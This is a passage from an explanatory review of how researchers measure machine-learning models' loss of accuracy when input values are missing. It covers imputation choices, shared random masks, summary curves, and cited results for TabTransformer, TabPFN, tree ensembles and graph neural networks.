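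Salvador and colleagues ran the last two of these tests with six ways of deleting values, at missing rates from 10% to 80%. With mean imputation, a classifier kept on average 95.8% of its complete-data accuracy when only the training data had gaps, but 89.0% when the test data had them too. This is plausible because errors across many training rows partly average out, while each test row with missing values has to be classified individually. Testing with gaps only in the training data would therefore understate the loss of accuracy for a hospital whose new records are also incomplete.

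### Filling the gaps

A degradation curve describes a model together with the method used to fill its missing values. The averages used for filling should come from the training data, because a deployed system may receive records one at a time. For every model, Cheng and colleagues filled each gap with the feature's training average or its most common category. They rejected zeros because they would add an artificial change to the data.

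Filling missing values the same way for every model makes the comparison more even, but it stops models from using their own methods of handling them. The robustness test in *FlagGAM* (2026) allowed models to use their own method if they had one, and filled missing values for the others with medians and most common categories. This compares whole systems, so a difference between two of them may come from the filling rather than the predictor.

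Some benchmarks measure how accurately a method restores missing values. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduces one called MissBench, which has 42 data sets and 11 patterns of gaps, nine of them MNAR. Accurate restoration is weak evidence of accurate prediction. Salvador and colleagues ranked methods by how well they restored numerical values and by classification accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 with gaps only in the training data and 0.32 with gaps in both training and test data, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This fits Le Morvan and Varoquaux's finding that better imputation improved predictions only slightly.

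### Repeating the test over random masks

A single random mask may spare the most important feature, so testers repeat each test with many masks. Cheng and colleagues averaged over up to 10,000 sets of removed features at each removal rate.

Giving every model the same masks, as the *FlagGAM* test did, makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that two models' scores each vary between masks with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because a mask that hides an important feature hurts both. The difference between the models then has a standard deviation of

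$$0.02\sqrt{2\,(1 - 0.8)} = 0.013$$

With separate masks for each model it would be 0.028, and the tester would need five times as many masks for the same precision.

The tester can also nest the masks, so that each higher missingness rate deletes the same entries as the lower rates plus some new ones. To do this, the tester gives each entry a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the entry when the rate exceeds its number, using the same numbers at every rate. This removes some of the random fluctuation from the performance curve.

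### Reducing the curve to one number

The table shows invented scores for three models. The average area is the area under the curve divided by the range of missingness rates.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average area | Share of score kept at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.756 | 61% |
| B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.778 | 72% |
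| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 100% |

The usual calculation joins the points with straight lines, which gives the two end points half the weight of the others. For model A, the average area is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.90}{2} + 0.86 + 0.78 + 0.66 + \frac{0.55}{2}\right) = 0.756$$

Model A is best on complete data, but model B has the larger area under its curve. The curves cross at about 30% missing, so the better choice depends on how incomplete the records will be. The area gives every missing rate equal weight, although the rates are seldom equally likely in use. It also depends on the highest rate tested. If the test stopped at 40% missing, the ranking would reverse, with an average area of 0.850 for A and 0.835 for B.

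The share of its score that a model keeps can be even more misleading. Model C keeps all of its score because its score was already low. The share is also misleading when guessing scores above zero. If the scores in the table are AUROCs, for which guessing gives 0.5, model A keeps 61% of its score at 80% missing but only 12.5% of its advantage over guessing, while model B keeps a third of its advantage. Salvador and colleagues' "recovery ratio", which divides accuracy with missing values by accuracy on complete data, has the same weakness.

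A small reversal of this kind appears in real results from Zhuo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BFHD*. They translated between two clinical assessments used for attention disorders and counted how many measurements they could predict within a set tolerance. With 20% of the source values missing, a comparison network kept 68% of the measurements it had predicted acceptably before, while their own method kept 51%. But their method still had the higher median number of acceptable measurements. Its median fell from 9 to 6.5, while the comparison network's fell from 7 to 6. The differences are small relative to the variation between training runs.

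### The best score that the remaining values allow

A model's score can fall because the model handles gaps badly or because the missing values contained information that the remaining values don't. Separating these causes requires comparing the model's score with the best score any model could reach from the remaining values.

The earlier example with the target $Y = X_1 + X_2$ shows the difference. A clean-trained model explains all of the target's variance when both features are present. The table gives the share it explains when $X_2$ is missing and replaced with zero.

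| Correlation between the features | Clean-trained model | Best possible model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72% | 90% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The model's score falls further when the features are uncorrelated, but no model could do better in that case. Nearly two thirds of the smaller fall with correlated features is avoidable. Judged by the curve alone, the model would therefore seem more robust with correlated features, even though it handles missing values worse there.

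In simulations, researchers can calculate the best possible score because they know how they generated the data. For real data, they can train a separate model on only the features that remain. Its score is a lower bound on the best possible score, since a better model might exist. This is practical when whole features disappear, but scattered gaps produce too many combinations of missing features to train a model for each. Researchers can then use the highest score that any tested method reaches at a given rate of missing values as a rough substitute.

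Most tests compare results with the score on complete data, which usually can't be matched when values are missing. Salvador and colleagues call a setting "hard" or "severe" when accuracy falls at least 5% below that score. Their method ranked best in such settings, but they chose those settings because existing methods did poorly in them. Since some poor results are due to chance, this selection would favour almost any new method.

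### An early test with TabTransformer

In *TabTransformer*, Huang, Khetan and colleagues (2020) tested how well a neural network for tabular data tolerates missing and noisy values. The network turns each category, such as "married" or "student", into an embedding, as a language model does with each token. Transformer layers then adjust each embedding according to the other categories in the same row. They compared this network with the same one without the Transformer layers, which is an ordinary neural network.

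Both networks trained on unaltered data, and only the test rows contained noise or missing values. In the noise test, random values from the same column replaced some of the categories. In the missing-value test, the average of the column's embeddings replaced each missing value. TabTransformer also has a special embedding for missing values, but the training data had too few of them for the network to learn it.

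TabTransformer's score fell more slowly than the ordinary network's in both tests. On one data set of telephone customers, the two were almost equally accurate without noise, but TabTransformer was clearly more accurate when there was a lot of noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can use the undamaged categories to compensate for a damaged one, which is a form of redundancy.

The test was narrow, using only three of the paper's 15 data sets. It removed no numerical values, so part of each row remained intact even at high missingness rates. It also omitted tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, although they were as accurate as TabTransformer on complete data. The results appear only in plots, with scores divided by TabTransformer's score on complete data.

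### Graph networks and the choice of benchmark

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another, using each item's features and those of its neighbours. Ferrini and colleagues tested ten methods for handling missing features in these networks and found that the usual data sets made nearly all of them look robust.

Three of those data sets, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, describe documents by the words they contain. Between 90% and 99% of the feature values are zero, because a document contains few of the possible words. Performance stayed high until about 85% to 90% of the values were missing. On four other data sets, with features such as sensor readings and medical measurements, performance mostly fell much earlier.

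Ferrini and colleagues attribute the difference to the zeros and support this with a theorem that limits how much information about the labels random gaps can remove. The limit shrinks as zeros become more common. For Cora, though, it is too loose to explain the flat curves. It allows a loss of about 0.098 bits per missing entry, or 140 bits for a document with all 1,433 entries missing. Cora's labels have seven possible values and so carry at most 2.8 bits each. Once more than about 2% of the entries are missing, the theorem therefore allows all the label information to be lost.

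Redundancy in the data is a simpler explanation for a flat curve. An average document in Cora contains about 18 of the listed words. Deleting half of the entries leaves about nine, and the network can also use the words in linked documents. The four new data sets have 5 to 15 features, against 500 to 3,703 in the old ones, so the two groups differ in the number of features as well as the share of zeros. The comparison still shows that a flat curve may be due more to the data than to the model.

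The study also varied the reason for the gaps:

- Uniform: every entry is equally likely to go missing.
- Whole rows: random items lose all their features.
- Informative features: features that are more useful for predicting the label lose more values.
- High values: a value is more likely to go missing if it is high.
- Revealing values: a value is more likely to go missing if it helps to identify the item's class.

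The table gives the area under the F1 curve for three methods on an artificial data set. F1 combines the share of a class that the network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. GOODIE uses labels that it spreads along the graph's links. The other two methods replace missing values with zeros, and the last also receives the mask.

| Gaps | GOODIE | Zeros | Zeros and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
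| Uniform | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Whole rows | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Informative features | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| High values | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Revealing values | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

GOODIE ranked first of ten methods with uniform gaps, scoring 0.771, but fell to 0.587 when revealing values went missing. It would have looked like the best choice in a test with only uniform gaps. Its score also fell by 0.10 when whole rows went missing at random, so its performance depends on more than whether the gaps are random.

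Adding the mask helped most on a data set of electrical sensors, where it raised the area from 0.64 to 0.80 even with uniform gaps. Those gaps contain no evidence about the label, so the network presumably used the mask to tell missing readings from real ones. Two other methods scored higher on that data set, at 0.84 and 0.86.

Ferrini and colleagues then tested networks on data whose values were missing for a different reason than in training. They trained the networks with half of the values missing, high values more often than low ones, and tested them with values missing uniformly. In most cases, the networks did worse with 25% of the test values missing uniformly than with 50% missing in the same way as in training. Varying only the proportion of missing values would not reveal this effect. The network with the mask remained among the best, although the change might have affected it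 most because it can learn why values were missing in training. The experiments covered only shifts from value-dependent gaps to uniform gaps or no gaps.

### Tree ensembles and TabPFN

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a transformer pretrained on many artificial tables. It takes the training rows of a new data set as input and predicts new rows without changing its weights. Cheng and colleagues compared the original TabPFN with tree ensembles and other neural networks. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy on yes-or-no tasks when they removed whole features from the test data.

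| Features removed | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN | Ordinary network | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 21.8% | 10.5% | 11.8% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 26.1% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 10.7% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 23.8% | 23.5% | 18.5% | 13.3% |

TabTransformer again lost less performance than an ordinary neural network, this time with numerical features missing too. XGBoost lost about twice as much as CatBoost with 20% and 40% of values missing, although both are tree ensembles, so the type of model does not determine how much performance it loses.

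A steep fall in accuracy can partly reflect a high starting accuracy, so these figures do not show that networks predict better than trees when features are missing. With every feature removed, all rows look the same, and each model gives the same answer for every row. At that point, XGBoost's accuracy had fallen by 37.5% and the ordinary network's by 27.1%. These falls depend only on each model's starting accuracy and which answer it gives. If a constant answer is right 55% of the time, a model that starts at 90% accuracy loses 39% of it, while one that starts at 75% loses 27%.

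A newer version, TabPFN-2.5, appears in Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026), in *Data Language Models*, a paper from the company SchemaLabs that promotes the company's own model. The comparison models had complete training data and random gaps in the test data. These are their average AUROCs:

| Missing | XGBoost, mean filling | XGBoost, filling from similar rows | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.934 |
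| 30% | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.887 |
| 50% | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.839 |
| 70% | 0.642 | 0.689 | 0.754 |

With 70% of values missing, changing only the method used to fill them changes XGBoost's score by almost 0.05. A vendor produced these figures, which is one reason for caution. Another is that they are meant to be averages over 15 data sets, but XGBoost's score with no missing values matches, to four decimal places, its published average over a larger set of 18.

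XGBoost's AUROC fell much less in the *FlagGAM* test than in Erol and colleagues' test. With half of the test entries missing at random, it fell by an average of 0.056 in the *FlagGAM* test, which used three data sets about heart disease, incomes and bank customers. At the same rate, it fell by 0.156 in Erol and colleagues' test with mean filling. Both tests deleted test values at random after training on complete data, so the data sets and the treatment of gaps probably account for most of the difference. The loss at a given missing rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

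FlagGAM adds up the effects of simple rules, such as whether blood pressure is above a threshold, and a missing value activates no rule. When values were removed, its AUROC fell by 0.039, compared with 0.052 for EBM, a similar additive model. When noise altered half of the numerical entries instead, AUROC fell by 0.023 for FlagGAM, 0.029 for EBM and 0.036 for XGBoost. The noise did not alter categorical entries, so these smaller falls do not show that noise is less harmful than missing values.

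*Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) compares a new method with TabPFN on data sets with up to 10% of values missing and on data sets with more than 10% missing. The two methods had similar AUROCs on most data sets in both groups, and no method was best on every data set. Two groups are too few to show how quickly either method gets worse as more values are missing.

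### Training for the gaps

The method that Salvador and colleagues propose trains the imputation and the classifier together, so that the filled values help the classifier instead of just resembling the missing ones. When the training and test data had the same kind and rate of gaps, it had almost no advantage. It kept 89.3% of the complete-data accuracy, compared with 89.0% for mean imputation. Changing the missingness rate between training and testing produced large differences on a smaller group of 36 data sets:

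| Missing in training | Missing in testing | Average difference in accuracy | Share of cases won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

In each case, the new method is compared with whichever other method had the highest test accuracy. It was slightly worse when the rate of missing values fell below 10% or rose from 10% to 30%, and much better when at least half of the test values were missing.

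The method also gained 15 to 18 points when the missing values were MCAR or MAR in training and MNAR in testing, but it lost 1 to 3 points whenever they were MAR in testing. The experiments do not show which part of the method helped. Its imputation step receives the mask, which marks the missing values, while the paper describes the alternatives as ordinary classifiers trained on filled-in data, so some of the gain may come from the mask.

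Training for gaps can reduce accuracy on complete records. *zScore-N* (Girish, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rates cryptocurrency wallets from 0 to 1,000. The researchers trained it to reproduce the scores of a fixed formula their company had used, which treated unrecorded values as zeros. One version was trained only on complete records. The other was trained with randomly hidden values and a mask showing which were missing, but its target was still the score for the complete record. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in points, relative to the formula's score on complete data.

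| Missing | Formula | Trained on complete records | Trained with gaps and the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 36.9 | 40.6 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 51.4 | 56.3 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 74.9 | 80.8 | 33.6 |
| 40% | 113.1 | 118.0 | 63.3 |

Training with gaps raised the error on complete records about ninefold but cut the error by more than half when 5% to 20% of values were missing. If incomplete wallets lack 10% of their values, the version trained with gaps has the lower average squared error as long as fewer than about 98% of wallets are complete. In one set of production records, 65% of wallets lacked a value in one particular field, so training with gaps was worthwhile. The company could also avoid much of the added error by using the version trained without gaps for complete records, which the mask identifies.

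Girish and colleagues credit the improvement to the mask, but only one of the two versions was trained with missing values. A third version, trained with missing values but without the mask, would separate the two effects. The task is also unusual because complete records determine the target exactly, whereas a patient's future illness is uncertain even with every test result.

### Data with natural gaps

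Artificial gaps may not resemble real ones, so Ferrini and colleagues also used RelBench, a set of prediction tasks from large databases with naturally missing values. They compared a standard graph network, which fills gaps with averages, with the same network plus the mask. Each result is an average over three runs. The first four tasks are scored by error, so lower is better, and the last is scored by AUROC, so higher is better.

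| Task | Values missing in the database | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at events | 12.2% | 0.263 | 0.255 |
| Adverse events in clinical trials | 23.9% | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Success of clinical-trial sites | 23.9% | 0.424 | 0.375 |
| Authors' publications | 0.07% | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| Top-three finishes in motor races | 9.4% | 0.755 | 0.768 |

The mask helped on all four tasks with many missing values, though the gain for adverse events was small relative to the variation between runs. It made no clear difference on the nearly complete publication data. It is unclear from these results whether the mask helped because the gaps were evidence about the answers or because it let the network ignore the filled-in values.

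A dataset with naturally missing values gives a model's score at only one level of missingness, because nobody can restore the values to find the score on complete data. A tester can delete more values, but for the clinical-trial data, the curve of score against missingness would start at 23.9%. The deleted values would also be missing for a different reason from the original ones, so the slope would show how the model responds to the tester's deletions and not necessarily to more of the gaps that occur in practice.
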